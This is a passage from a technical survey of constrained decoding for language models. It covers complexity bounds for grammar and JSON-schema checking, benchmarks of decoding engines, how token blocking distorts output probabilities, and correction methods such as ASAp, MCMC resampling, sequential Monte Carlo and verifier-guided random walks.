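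Under the known lower bounds, general parsers cannot run much faster than cubic time without a breakthrough in matrix multiplication. *Fast Context-Free Grammar Parsing Requires Fast Boolean Matrix Multiplication* (Lee, 2002) considers parsers that can report which grammar symbol accounts for each stretch of the text. Suppose such a parser handles a text of $n$ symbols, under a grammar of size $g$, in time of order $g\,n^{3-\varepsilon}$. Lee shows how to turn it into an algorithm that multiplies $m \times m$ matrices of zeros and ones in time of order $m^{3-\varepsilon/3}$. Matrix multiplication algorithms faster than $m^3$ exist, but the fastest are impractical. This explains why nobody has found a practical general parser that is much faster than cubic.

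Lee's proof encodes the matrices in the grammar, so the grammar is far larger than the text. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the text has 36 symbols and the grammar has up to about three million rules. Programming languages have fixed grammars that are much shorter than most programs, so this bound has little relevance to them.

In *If the Current Clique Algorithms are Optimal, so is Valiant's Parser*, Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams (2015) remove this limitation with a single fixed grammar. They turn a graph into a string that the grammar accepts exactly when the graph contains a $k$-clique, meaning $k$ nodes that are all connected to one another. A program that recognises strings of length $n$ in time $T(n)$ can then find $k$-cliques in graphs with $n$ nodes in time of order $T(n^{k/3+1})$. If the best known clique algorithms are optimal, no recogniser for this grammar can be faster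 than Valiant's 1975 parser, the fastest known, which takes as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. For methods that avoid fast matrix multiplication, the bound is essentially cubic.

This bound also applies to token blocking. To decide whether to allow the end marker, the program must determine whether the text so far belongs to the language, which is the recognition problem. Because it must do this after every token, it must solve the online version, in which the text arrives one symbol at a time. *Online Context-Free Recognition in OMv Time* (Dudek and Gawrychowski, 2024) gives the best upper bound for that version, $n^3/2^{\Omega(\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is only slightly below cubic.

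The assumption about cliques has less evidence behind it than it did in 2015. The Exponential Time Hypothesis supported it by implying that the time to find a $k$-clique must grow as $n$ to some multiple of $k$, but that hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. The assumption still stands because the new 3-SAT algorithms don't directly help with finding cliques, just as they don't directly help with knapsack problems.

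None of these bounds applies to deterministic grammars, which describe JSON and most other formats that programs exchange. The bounds matter for an engine that accepts any grammar its users supply, and then only for long texts. At 1,000 symbols, $n^3$ is a billion steps, which take roughly a second, while the model needs several seconds to write the text. At 10,000 symbols, $n^3$ is a trillion steps, and the parser becomes the bottleneck.

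### Arbitrary JSON schemas

Besides requiring valid JSON syntax, a JSON schema can require particular fields, limit lengths and combine conditions. These features make exact prefix checking intractable.

Suppose a schema requires $m$ true-or-false fields and lists conditions such as "$v_1$ is true or $v_3$ is false". JSON Schema can express these conditions with `allOf`, which requires every condition in a list, and `anyOf`, which requires at least one. Validating a finished document is quick. But the opening brace has a valid completion only if some assignment satisfies all the conditions, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. As with knapsack constraints, an overly strict checker does not avoid this problem if the engine must still find a valid document whenever one exists.

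Schemas can also contain definitions that refer to themselves, such as a tree whose branches are also trees. With `allOf`, a schema can require one tree to fit many such definitions at once. Deciding whether such a tree exists is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no exact prefix checker for arbitrary schemas can run in time polynomial in the schema's size, even if P = NP.

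An engine that accepts every schema must therefore sometimes take very long or enforce a constraint that differs from the schema. The alternative is to refuse difficult schemas. The problem is hard in the size of the schema, not the length of the text, so an operator who uses one schema for years can accept a slow compilation.

### What current engines cover, and how fast they run

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on thousands of real schemas. For each engine, it counted how many schemas the engine accepted without an error and how many had a valid output, with one output generated per schema. The table gives both percentages for three of the paper's ten collections.

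| Engine | Function calls: accepted, valid | Medium GitHub schemas: accepted, valid | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted, valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 100, 90 | 100, 38 | 100, 13 |
| Guidance | 98, 96 | 79, 69 | 60, 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98, 95 | 77, 57 | 61, 39 |
| XGrammar | 100, 93 | 79, 52 | 69, 28 |
| Outlines | 99, 95 | 72, 29 | 47, 3 |
| OpenAI | 89, 89 | 13, 12 | 9, 9 |

The first five rows use a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, while OpenAI's engine ran with the company's own model. On hard schemas, OpenAI's engine accepted 9% of the requests and produced a valid output for all of them. XGrammar accepted 69% but failed to produce a valid output for well over half of those.

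A method proven to produce valid output can fail this often because the proof covers the constraint that the engine enforces, which may be looser than the schema. Geng and colleagues also ran the open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid document in 38 categories and Guidance in one. However, Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts. It often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes on features as ordinary as a minimum or maximum number of list items. These shortcomings come largely from the engineering of early 2025 software, not from the hardness results.

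Generation can be faster with blocking than without it. When the constraint leaves only one way to continue, as with the name of the next required field, the engine can write the text without running the model. In Geng and colleagues' tests on function calls, Llama-3.1-8B took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints and 6.4 with Guidance, which skips these model calls. Llama.cpp and Outlines took about 30, and Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

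Compilation time matters more now that AI agents choose among many tools, because each request may need a new combination of schemas. Li and colleagues simulated this by giving each of 100 requests ten tools drawn at random from 1,908. No complete grammar recurred, but a quarter of the component structures did, and the share rose to 96% with 500 tools per request. Their engine, XGrammar-2, reuses these structures. It compiled tool-calling grammars in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor took more than a second. Complete requests took at most 6% longer than they did without constraints.

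In October 2026 Asadulaev reported a further gain from writing forced text directly. On a laptop, this reduced the number of model runs for six data-extraction tasks from 343 to 226, and the tasks finished 1.28 times as fast as with the best mode of llguidance, an engine from the developers of Guidance. All three comparisons were made by developers of one of the engines tested, and each found the developers' own engine fastest. Li and colleagues measured more than a millisecond of overhead per token for llguidance on one tool-calling format, though the related Guidance engine led the earlier benchmark. The rankings are therefore less reliable than the overall finding that a good engine adds little or no time for ordinary schemas.

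### Well-typed code and other program properties

A program can have correct syntax and still fail to compile. Mündler and colleagues found that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from open models were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects a string, and only 6% were syntax errors.

An ordinary type checker cannot serve as a prefix checker, because it checks finished programs and reports an error for an unfinished one. Mündler and colleagues built an automaton that also keeps track of declared variables and their types. Suppose the text so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and the function requires a string. Closing the parenthesis would be a type error, but adding `.toString()` first would turn the number into a string. To find out whether the required type can be reached, the automaton searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose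 edges are operations. From "number", it follows the edge for `.toString` to "function that returns a string", and then the edge for a function call to "string".

Blocking invalid tokens reduced compilation errors by more than half in TypeScript programs generated by models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. It raised the share of correct programs by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, since a well-typed program can still do the wrong thing. Finished programs should contain no type errors within the supported part of TypeScript, so the remaining compilation errors presumably come mainly from programs that never finished.

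The underlying question, whether any expression has a required type, is called type inhabitation. It is hard even in the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal language consisting only of functions, where finding an expression of a given type amounts to finding a proof in a form of propositional logic. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If functions can be fully generic over types, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The question is often easier in practical languages, because in many cases a literal or a null value has the required type.

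Properties of what a program does are generally undecidable. Suppose the generated text must be a program that eventually halts, and the part written so far first runs another program to the end. The text has a valid completion exactly when that other program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

A prefix checker can be impossible to build even when checking the finished text is easy. Suppose a valid text is a mathematical statement followed by a formal proof of it. A proof checker can verify the finished text quickly, but a prefix checker given only the statement must decide whether it is provable, which is undecidable for ordinary arithmetic. A token limit makes the question decidable because only finitely many proofs fit, but trying them all takes exponential time, and a method that always answered in polynomial time would imply P =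 NP.

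## How blocking tokens distorts probabilities, and what correction costs

Suppose a model generates three fair random bits, and a string is valid unless it is 111. The model generates the seven valid strings equally often, so each has probability 1/7 under the conditional distribution. Token blocking does nothing before the last bit, because every shorter prefix has a valid completion. After 11, it forbids another 1, so the model must write 0. The string 110 therefore has probability 1/4, and the other six have probability 1/8 each. Botta and colleagues use this example to show that a method can check every token perfectly and still fail to sample from the conditional distribution.

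The total variation distance in this case is $1/4 - 1/7$, or about 0.11, and it roughly halves with each extra bit. Other constraints distort the probabilities more. In an example from Park and colleagues, the valid strings are 00000 and every five-bit string that starts with 1. With fair bits, each of these 17 strings should have probability 1/17. Blocking gives 00000 probability 1/2, because the first bit is 0 half the time and 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0. The distance is therefore $1/2 - 1/17$, or about 0.44.

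### What blocking leaves out

An exact sampler multiplies each token's probability by the value function, which is the model's chance of finishing validly after that token. Blocking treats that chance as 1 whenever it is above zero. In the three-bit example, the value is 1 after a first 0 and 3/4 after a first 1. An exact sampler therefore starts with a 1 with probability 3/7, while blocking does so with probability 1/2.

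The effect on a whole text has a simple formula. Let $Z_i$ be the combined probability of the allowed tokens at step $i$. Blocking divides by $Z_i$ when it rescales, so if every run ends in a valid text, it generates a valid text $x$ with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{W(x)}, \qquad W(x) = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n.$$

The correct probability is $\pi(x)/p$, so blocking multiplies it by $p/W(x)$. Texts with a small $W(x)$, which the model produces only after blocking has removed most of the probability along the way, appear too often. For 110, $W = 1/2$ and $p = 7/8$, so it appears 7/4 times as often as it should. The other six strings have $W = 1$, so each appears 7/8 times as often as it should.

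If $W$ is the same for every valid text, blocking does not distort the probabilities. For example, when the constraint requires an even number of ones, blocking forbids one value of the last bit in every run, but $W$ is always 1/2, so the output follows the conditional distribution exactly.

Because $W$ is never more than 1, the KL divergence of the conditional distribution from blocking's distribution is at most $\ln(1/p)$. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove that for any $p$ there are a model and a constraint for which the divergence is of this order. The theorem shows how large the bias can be. It does not establish their claim that the bias is universal, and blocking has no bias in the even-ones example.

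In their example, a shop's catalogue lists "soccer gloves" and "used soccer shoes" but not "soccer shoes". When a customer asks for soccer shoes, the model assigns probability 0.06 to the gloves and 0.324 to the used shoes. With blocking, the model starts with "soccer" 60% of the time and can then only continue with "gloves", so it recommends the gloves with probability 0.6. The probability of the used shoes rises to 0.36.

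Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, measured the distortion for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits. They drew 1,000 texts per grammar from the unmodified model, kept the valid ones and compared each one's probability with and without blocking. The KL divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.52 and averaged 0.16. If these figures are in nats, as is usual, a divergence of 0.16 means a total variation distance of at most 0.29. This method requires the unmodified model to write valid texts often, so it can't show how large the distortion is for rarely satisfied constraints, where the upper limit of $\ln(1/p)$ is much higher.

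### Learning from the blocked tokens

Park and colleagues proposed a correction called adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures, or ASAp. It improves its estimates of the value function from one run to the next:

1. Set the estimate to 1 for every prefix that has a valid completion and to 0 for every other prefix.
2. Generate a text, choosing each token with probability proportional to the model's probability times the estimate.
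3. Go back through the text from the end. At each prefix, replace the estimate with the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities.
4. Generate the next text with the new estimates.

The first run uses ordinary blocking. In the three-bit example, the estimates don't change until a run produces 110, which takes four runs on average. In that run, half of the model's probability after 11 went to a forbidden token, so the estimate for 11 drops to 1/2 and the estimate for 1 drops to 3/4. Every later run samples all seven strings with equal probability. With $D$ bits, it takes $2^{D-1}$ runs on average to reach the one that changes the estimates.

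Park and colleagues prove that the estimates are never too low and approach the true values as the runs accumulate, but they do not establish how many runs this takes. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must encounter each error before it can correct for it. If the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text, ASAp performs about as badly as rejection sampling.

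Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 36 problems, taking 2,000 samples for each. In 15 problems the model had to write programs that manipulate text, in 15 formulas about bits, and in six parse trees of English sentences. They measured error partly by comparing the expected probability of an output with its target value. ASAp reduced the total squared error from 2.26 to 1.24 on the text programs and from 1.85 to 0.80 on the bit formulas, but raised it from 0.11 to 0.16 on the parse trees. On some problems the KL divergence had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

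With fewer samples, ASAp can be worse than no correction. Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, and on 11 of their 14 grammars its output was further from the conditional distribution than that of plain blocking. Its average divergence was 0.35, against 0.16 for blocking, and each output took 16.6 seconds, against 3.0. On a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, one output took 84 minutes. These results are consistent with the convergence proof, which gives no bound on the number of samples needed. ASAp lowers its estimates for the prefixes it has visited, which makes it more likely to sample unvisited ones, where the estimates are still 1 and may be far too high.

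Özgü and colleagues propose a method that learns its estimates in advance from the parser's internal state, a form of learned lookahead. Its simpler full version had an average divergence of 0.04 and took 2.5 seconds per output.

### Revising a valid text

Another approach starts with a valid text and keeps revising it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that make random changes to a sample and accept or reject each change so that, in the long run, every sample appears as often as it should. The algorithm works like this:

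1. Generate a valid text $x$ with token blocking.
2. Choose a point in $x$, discard everything after it and generate a new ending with blocking. Call the result $y$.
3. Replace $x$ with $y$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(y)\, r(x \mid y)}{\pi(x)\, r(y \mid x)}\right\},$$
where $r(y \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $y$ from $x$. Otherwise keep $x$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then output the current text.

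The satisfaction probability $p$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the program does not need to know it. The paper tests three ways to choose the cutting point. The "uniform" version gives every position the same chance, the "priority" version favours positions where the model was uncertain, and the "restart" version always discards the whole text.

For the restart version, the fraction simplifies to $W(y)/W(x)$. In the three-bit example, the chain accepts every proposal to leave 110 but only half of the proposals to move to it. The probability of 110 falls from 0.25 to 0.156 after one step and to 0.145 after two, close to the target of 0.143.

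The paper proves that the total variation distance never increases from one step to the next and tends to zero. This is stronger than the guarantee for ASAp, but neither guarantee bounds the number of steps.

A standard argument gives a convergence bound for the restart version. Since $W \le 1$, blocking generates every valid text with at least $p$ times its conditional probability, so from any current text, a step leads to $y$ with probability at least $p \cdot \pi(y \mid C)$. Each step is at least as good as drawing a fresh exact sample with probability $p$ and otherwise doing something arbitrary. After $k$ steps the distance is at most $(1-p)^k$, which is also the chance that $k$ draws all fail in rejection sampling. In the worst case, this bound does not guarantee faster convergence than rejection sampling, although the program has a valid text to output at every stage.

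Measured progress is much faster. With Llama-3.1-8B on Park and colleagues' benchmarks, ten steps of the uniform version reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 2.1 relative to plain blocking. The priority version reduced it by a factor of 2.4 and the restart version by 5.1. Compared with ten steps of ASAp, the three versions had KL divergences lower by factors of 4.0, 5.1 and 8.7, respectively. Ten steps of the restart version require generating 11 texts for each output.

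These estimates come from 100 runs of each method, and they compare probabilities only on texts that at least one run found. If every method missed a large group of valid texts, the estimates would not show it.

In the paper's SQLite task, only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs were valid, so $p$ is about 0.004. The bound would then require about 1,150 steps for a distance of 0.01. The paper used at most ten steps, so its evidence of convergence on this task is experimental.

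### Weighting several drafts

The method of Ye and colleagues generates drafts with blocking and accepts each draft $x$ with probability $W(x)$, repeating until it accepts one. Since $q(x)\,W(x) = \pi(x)$, accepted texts follow the conditional distribution exactly. But the average chance of acceptance is $p$, so the method needs $1/p$ drafts on average, the same number as rejection sampling.

To save time, the program gives up after $K$ rejections, generates $K$ new drafts and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Ye and colleagues do prove an error bound for a finite $K$. The KL divergence is at most a constant times

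$$\frac{(1-p)^K}{p}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}} + \frac{1-p}{K}\right).$$

This bound falls quickly with $K$ when the model usually satisfies the constraint. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 4$, however, it is about 29, while the divergence of plain blocking cannot exceed $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The bound is therefore not useful for rare constraints unless $K$ is large.

Computing a weight exactly requires the total probability $Z$ of the allowed tokens at every step, and thus a check of the whole vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this with adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which extends their method of removing invalid tokens and redrawing. After finding a valid token for the text, the program continues drawing from the tokens it has not removed until it gets a second valid one, which it uses only for the estimate. If it removed $n_0$ tokens with total probability $\psi$ before the first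 valid token and $n_1$ more before the second, the estimate is

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1-\psi}{n_0+n_1+1}.$$

After the prefix 11 in the three-bit example, the estimate is 1 with probability 1/4, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1/4 with probability 1/2. The average is exactly 1/2, the true value of $Z$. Individual estimates can be far off, but the next stage only needs them to be unbiased. Lipkin and colleagues found that the program usually checks only two or three tokens per step.

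The next stage, sequential Monte Carlo, extends several unfinished texts, called particles, at once and periodically replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. As the number of particles grows, the output distribution approaches the conditional distribution. This result also describes only the limit and doesn't bound how many particles are needed to get within a given distance of the conditional distribution.

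Lipkin and colleagues tested five tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The table gives the score out of 100 and the seconds per problem. "Ten draws" means drawing ten unconstrained texts and discarding the invalid ones.

| Task | No constraint | Blocking | Ten draws | Weighted blocking, five particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 (0.8 s) | 56.9 (1.1 s) | 60.0 (2.8 s) | 60.8 (5.3 s) |
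| JSON documents | 68.3 (2.4 s) | 78.1 (3.8 s) | 84.5 (6.2 s) | 90.3 (10.5 s) |
| Formal descriptions of goals | 3.2 (1.1 s) | 18.0 (0.8 s) | 20.5 (4.6 s) | 52.8 (2.6 s) |
| Drug-like molecules | 15.0 (0.5 s) | 56.8 (0.6 s) | 53.9 (2.0 s) | 56.8 (1.5 s) |
| Text patterns | 57.0 (0.1 s) | 99.3 (0.1 s) | 78.1 (0.3 s) | 99.0 (0.4 s) |

Weighting helped on the first three tasks and made no difference on the last two, for which Lipkin and colleagues had exact prefix checkers. On the first three, the checker sometimes accepts a prefix that has no valid completion, and the weights allow the program to abandon it. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding dead ends rather than from restoring the model's relative probabilities. The JSON score, for instance, measures only whether the document is valid. Lipkin and colleagues did not measure the distance from the conditional distribution on any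 task.

Dang and colleagues try to reduce the number of particles by generating better drafts. They train a hidden Markov model, which has a limited number of internal states, to imitate the language model's output. If a finite automaton can check the constraint, the backward calculation for finite-state models gives the exact probability that the hidden Markov model will complete a draft validly. The program uses this probability to favour promising tokens, and sequential Monte Carlo corrects for the difference between the two models.

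They tested this on 1,000 function-calling problems in JSON with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose from 66.5% with one particle to 71.6% with 16, compared with a rise from 66.4% to 69.7% with ordinary blocking. Ordinary blocking left nearly 5% of outputs invalid at the token limit, which again accounts for part of the difference. The largest hidden Markov model raised the time per token from 1.8 to 17.3 milliseconds, and preparing it took about five hours on a graphics processor.

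On 500 database questions, the guided method scored 56.2% with one particle, while ordinary blocking scored 59.8%. With eight particles, the guided method scored 69.1% and ordinary blocking scored 67.2%. A rule that only made sure a valid ending would fit within the token limit scored 69.0% without a hidden Markov model. With 500 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. Dang and colleagues treat rejection sampling as the correct reference, but they compare other methods with it on task scores, not probabilities.

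### Why correction can be fast when the worst case is hard

Sampling from the conditional distribution is intractable in the worst case, even when blocking is easy. To see what these methods would do in such a case, consider a version of the model that writes random values for 40 variables, then always stops if they satisfy a logical formula and stops with probability $2^{-80}$ if they don't. The constraint is that the text must end right after the 40 values.

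Every assignment now has a valid ending, so blocking is trivial and never fails. It picks uniformly from about a trillion assignments. But if the formula has one solution, the conditional distribution puts almost all its probability on that solution. A Markov chain would accept every move from one failed assignment to another, because they all have the same weight, and its output would look as if it had converged. Weighted particles would also have equal weights. All these methods would need about a trillion runs to find the solution, and the only sign of a problem would be the tiny value of $Z$ at the last step.

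The methods work quickly on ordinary grammars because blocking already generates the important texts fairly often. An average divergence of 0.16 nats means blocking typically underweights a text from the conditional distribution by a factor of only about 1.2, which a few steps or particles can correct. Nobody has proved that ordinary grammars and trained models always behave this way, and short experiments could miss exceptions.

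### Whether the distortion makes outputs worse

In Lipkin and colleagues' tests, blocking scored higher than no constraint on all five tasks, so its distortion usually does less harm than invalid outputs do. But the distortion can still make an answer wrong. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, for a binary string that ends with a 1. Without a constraint, the model complied about 90% of the time. When they used blocking to enforce their five-bit grammar, only 30% of the strings ended with a 1, because every string that started with 0 had to be 00000.

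The evidence from their programming problems is mixed. Compared with blocking, ASAp produced correct bit formulas 38% more often but correct text programs 73% less often. Results on individual problems varied even more. On one, 1,588 of 2,000 ASAp samples were correct, against 12 with blocking. On another, 69 were correct with ASAp and 363 with blocking. Park and colleagues explain that ASAp converged slowly on the second problem, where blocking happened to favour the most likely answer. Restoring the model's original probabilities can help only if they favour correct answers.

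The clearest evidence of harm comes from Ye and colleagues, whose models had to name one of about six million Wikipedia pages. In identifying which page a phrase refers to, correction with $K = 4$ raised the average score from 0.768 to 0.800 for one model and from 0.776 to 0.789 for another. On document retrieval, it raised the score from 0.616 to 0.640. Dead ends cannot explain these gains, because a fixed list of titles makes exact prefix checking easy.

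They reported a larger gain, from 0.600 to 0.735, when Llama-3.2-3B searched for relevant pages without special training. But the score was already 0.640 with $K = 1$, which they expect to perform the same as ordinary blocking, so part of this gain is probably noise or a difference in implementation. Running with $K = 4$ also took nearly four times as long as with $K = 1$.

The SQLite experiment in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* directly tests the methods on a task that needs variety. It used each method to generate 100 test files and gave them to a program that mutates such files to search for bugs. After an hour, testing that started from plain blocking's files had covered 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 32.7% for five steps of the priority version and 33.7% for ten steps. For a parser of XML, another data format, ten steps raised coverage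 from 10.7% to 12.8%.

The restart version came closest to the conditional distribution but reached only 32.4% on SQLite, slightly less than the priority version. The paper suggests that the priority version may be better at producing variants of the same file, which are useful for finding new branches. Someone looking for bugs wants files that behave differently from one another, and the model's probabilities only roughly indicate which files will.

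## Guiding generation with estimates of future success

Token blocking checks only whether a prefix can still lead to a valid text, while the value function $V$ gives the probability that it will. A program that has exact values of $V$ can sample from the conditional distribution in a single pass. A program that has only estimates of $V$ can still sample from a distribution very close to it, but it has to use the estimates carefully and make extra queries to compensate for their errors.

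### The exact rule

At each step, multiply the model's probability for each possible next token by the value function after that token, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$q(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}) = \frac{\pi(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})\; V(x_1 \ldots x_i)}{V(x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})}.$$

The denominator makes the next-token probabilities sum to 1 because the current chance of success is the average, over the next token, of the chance of success after it. When we multiply all $n$ steps together, each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and leave $\pi(x)\,V(x)/V(\text{empty text})$. The value of a finished text is 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and the value of the empty text is $p$. A valid text therefore has probability $\pi(x)/p$, which is the correct conditional probability.

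The rule also works for soft targets, with $V$ defined as the expected final weight instead of the probability of success.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, explain the saving in terms of coverage, the largest ratio of the target's probability to the model's. Rejecting whole texts takes about as many draws as this ratio for a whole text. With exact values, a program can accept or reject one token at a time, and the computation per token depends on the ratio for a single token. In the earlier example of coin flips with a single valid string, the ratio is $2^n$ for the whole string but only 2 for each bit.

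It matters that the program samples in proportion to these products instead of taking the token with the highest value. Suppose the final score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model is equally likely to start with either of two tokens. The first leads to a score of 1 with a probability of one in a million, and to 0 otherwise. The second always leads to a score of 0.000002. A greedy program chooses the second token because its value is twice as high, and ends up with a score close to 0. The exact rule chooses the first token a third of the time and, when it does, always reaches a score of 1. Rohatgi and colleagues use a similar example to show that beam search, which keeps several of the highest-valued drafts at once, can fail in the same way even with perfect values.

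### How small errors build up

Computing $V$ exactly can be as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, so developers usually train a second neural network to estimate it. They generate many texts with the base model, record whether each one is valid, and use least squares to fit the network to predict that result from each prefix. Researchers call such networks process verifiers or process reward models. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the estimates $\hat V$ would converge to $V$. In practice they have errors, and the obvious method is to substitute $\hat V$ for $V$ in the exact rule and hope that the errors stay small.

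Rohatgi and colleagues give a simple example in which they don't. The model writes $n$ letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a text is valid if it contains no c. The correct sampler writes a and b equally often. Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the last letter is a, and is otherwise perfect. The guided program then writes a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ at nearly every step.

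With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability of an a is 52.4% instead of 50%. In a text of 100 letters, the average number of a's rises from 50 to about 52.4, or half a standard deviation, and the total variation distance is about 0.19. In a text of 10,000 letters, the average rises by 238, nearly five standard deviations, and the distance is about 0.98. The shift grows in proportion to $n$, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the distance is of order $\min(\varepsilon\sqrt n, 1)$. The estimates would have to become more accurate as the texts got longer to keep this distance small.

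The errors reduce fidelity, but all of these outputs are still valid. An estimate within a constant factor of the true value is zero exactly when the true value is zero, so the program never writes a c.

An estimate can also be roughly right but come too late to help. In a second example from the paper, the model flips fair coins, and the target multiplies a string's weight by $e \approx 2.72$ for each 1 it contains, so each bit should be 1 with probability 0.73. The verifier returns the correct value for the prefix without its last bit. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the correct value for the full prefix, but it is the same for both choices of the next bit, so the guided program flips fair coins, as it would without a verifier. The estimate reflects each bit one step later, so a program that could go back and change its last bit could still benefit.

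Errors do not build up if the estimates are consistent, meaning that the estimate for a prefix equals the model-weighted average of the estimates one token later. Consistent estimates are the exact values for some slightly different target, and the guided program samples from that target. In the three-letter example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each estimate differs by about 5% from the average of the estimates one letter later. Training a network by least squares does not ensure that its estimates are consistent.

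### A walk that can go back

Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum dealt with this problem in 1989, long before language models. They wanted to turn approximate counts of the solutions to a problem into random solutions, and the methods of the time let errors in the counts build up along the way. Their answer was a random walk that sometimes undoes its last choice. The algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, which they call VGB, generalises this walk from uniform distributions to any language model and from counts to estimated values. It works like this:

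1. Start with the empty text.
2. With probability 1/2, do nothing in this round. (This is a technical device that makes the walk settle down.)
3. Otherwise, either delete the last token or add a new one. The weight for deleting is $\hat V$ of the current prefix. The weight for adding a particular token is the model's probability for that token times $\hat V$ of the longer prefix. Choose among these moves in proportion to their weights.
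4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds. Output the current text if it is finished, and otherwise start again.

Take the three-letter example with texts of only two letters, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and exact scores for finished texts. After multiplying the weights in each row by a common factor, which does not affect the choice, we get whole numbers:

| Current text | Delete a letter | Add a | Add b | Add c |
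|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| a | 11 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| b | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| aa, ab, ba or bb | 5 | – | – | – |

The faulty estimate makes the walk move to *a* slightly too often, with probability 11/21, but it also makes the walk go back from *a* slightly too often.

In the long run these effects cancel exactly. The weight for adding a letter equals the weight for deleting it again, so the walk eventually spends time at each text in proportion to the sum of that text's weights. The sums are 21 for the empty text, 21 for a, 20 for b, and 5 for each of the four finished texts. The finished texts are therefore equally likely, as they are under the conditional distribution.

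The weight of the link between a prefix and the one before it is the model's probability of the prefix times $\hat V$ of the prefix. A finished text has only one link, and if the program uses an exact outcome checker for finished texts, that link's weight is $\pi(x)$ for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one. Wrong estimates for unfinished prefixes change how long the walk spends on them, but not the relative probabilities of the finished texts. If the final scores are estimates too, some bias remains however long the walk runs.

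Letting the walk delete text makes generation slower. With exact values, the weight for deleting equals the total weight for adding, so the walk shortens the text as often as it lengthens it. The text's length then changes like a random walk along a line, which needs on the order of $n^2$ moves to travel a distance of $n$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, if every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth, about $n^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$ rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the distribution of finished outputs within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target. The walk is at a finished text with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)n)$, so a program may have to restart about $n$ times, for a total of about $n^3$ rounds. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts, a technique Thomas Hayes and Sinclair published in 2010, reduces the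 total to about $n^2$.

In the three-letter example with 1,000 letters, $n^2$ is a million, while drawing whole texts until one satisfies the constraint would take about $10^{176}$ draws on average. The estimates can be off by a factor of two everywhere, and they do not have to become more accurate as the text gets longer.

### What the estimates must already know

However, the theorem requires the estimates to be zero exactly where the true value is zero, so they reveal which prefixes the model can still complete validly. For the model of Pachet and Roy that checks a logical formula, this information would be enough to decide whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard. The hard part of conditioning is therefore getting rough estimates for every prefix, which the walk assumes are already available.

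Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse a weaker assumption, under which the estimates only have to be accurate on average over prefixes from the target distribution, and the final scores may be estimates as well. The resulting guarantee is weaker too. After roughly $n^5/\delta^4$ rounds, the walk gives each valid text at least $\delta/(48n(1+\varepsilon)^2)$ of its correct probability, except for a set of texts with a total probability of $\delta$ under the target. This prevents the walk from missing large groups of texts, but it can still distort their probabilities considerably.

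Some natural assumptions about the verifier's accuracy are too weak for any algorithm to succeed. Least-squares training tends to make the absolute error small on average over the base model's own texts. Suppose the model flips 60 fair coins and only one string is valid. After 30 correct bits, the true chance of success is $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. A verifier that reports zero for every prefix of up to 30 bits therefore has a tiny absolute error, but a program that relies on it has to guess the first half of the string, which takes around a billion attempts. The estimates need to be accurate relative to the true chance of success. When the constraint is rarely satisfied, this kind of accuracy is the hardest to learn from samples, because nearly all the training texts are failures.

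### Brackets and test cases

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues trained the verifiers in the usual way, so nobody knows whether the estimates met the theorem's conditions. They also stopped the walk at the first finished text instead of after a fixed number of rounds, which saves time but brings back some bias. In the two-letter example, the first finished text starts with "a" 51.2% of the time, compared with 52.4% under left-to-right guidance and the correct 50%.

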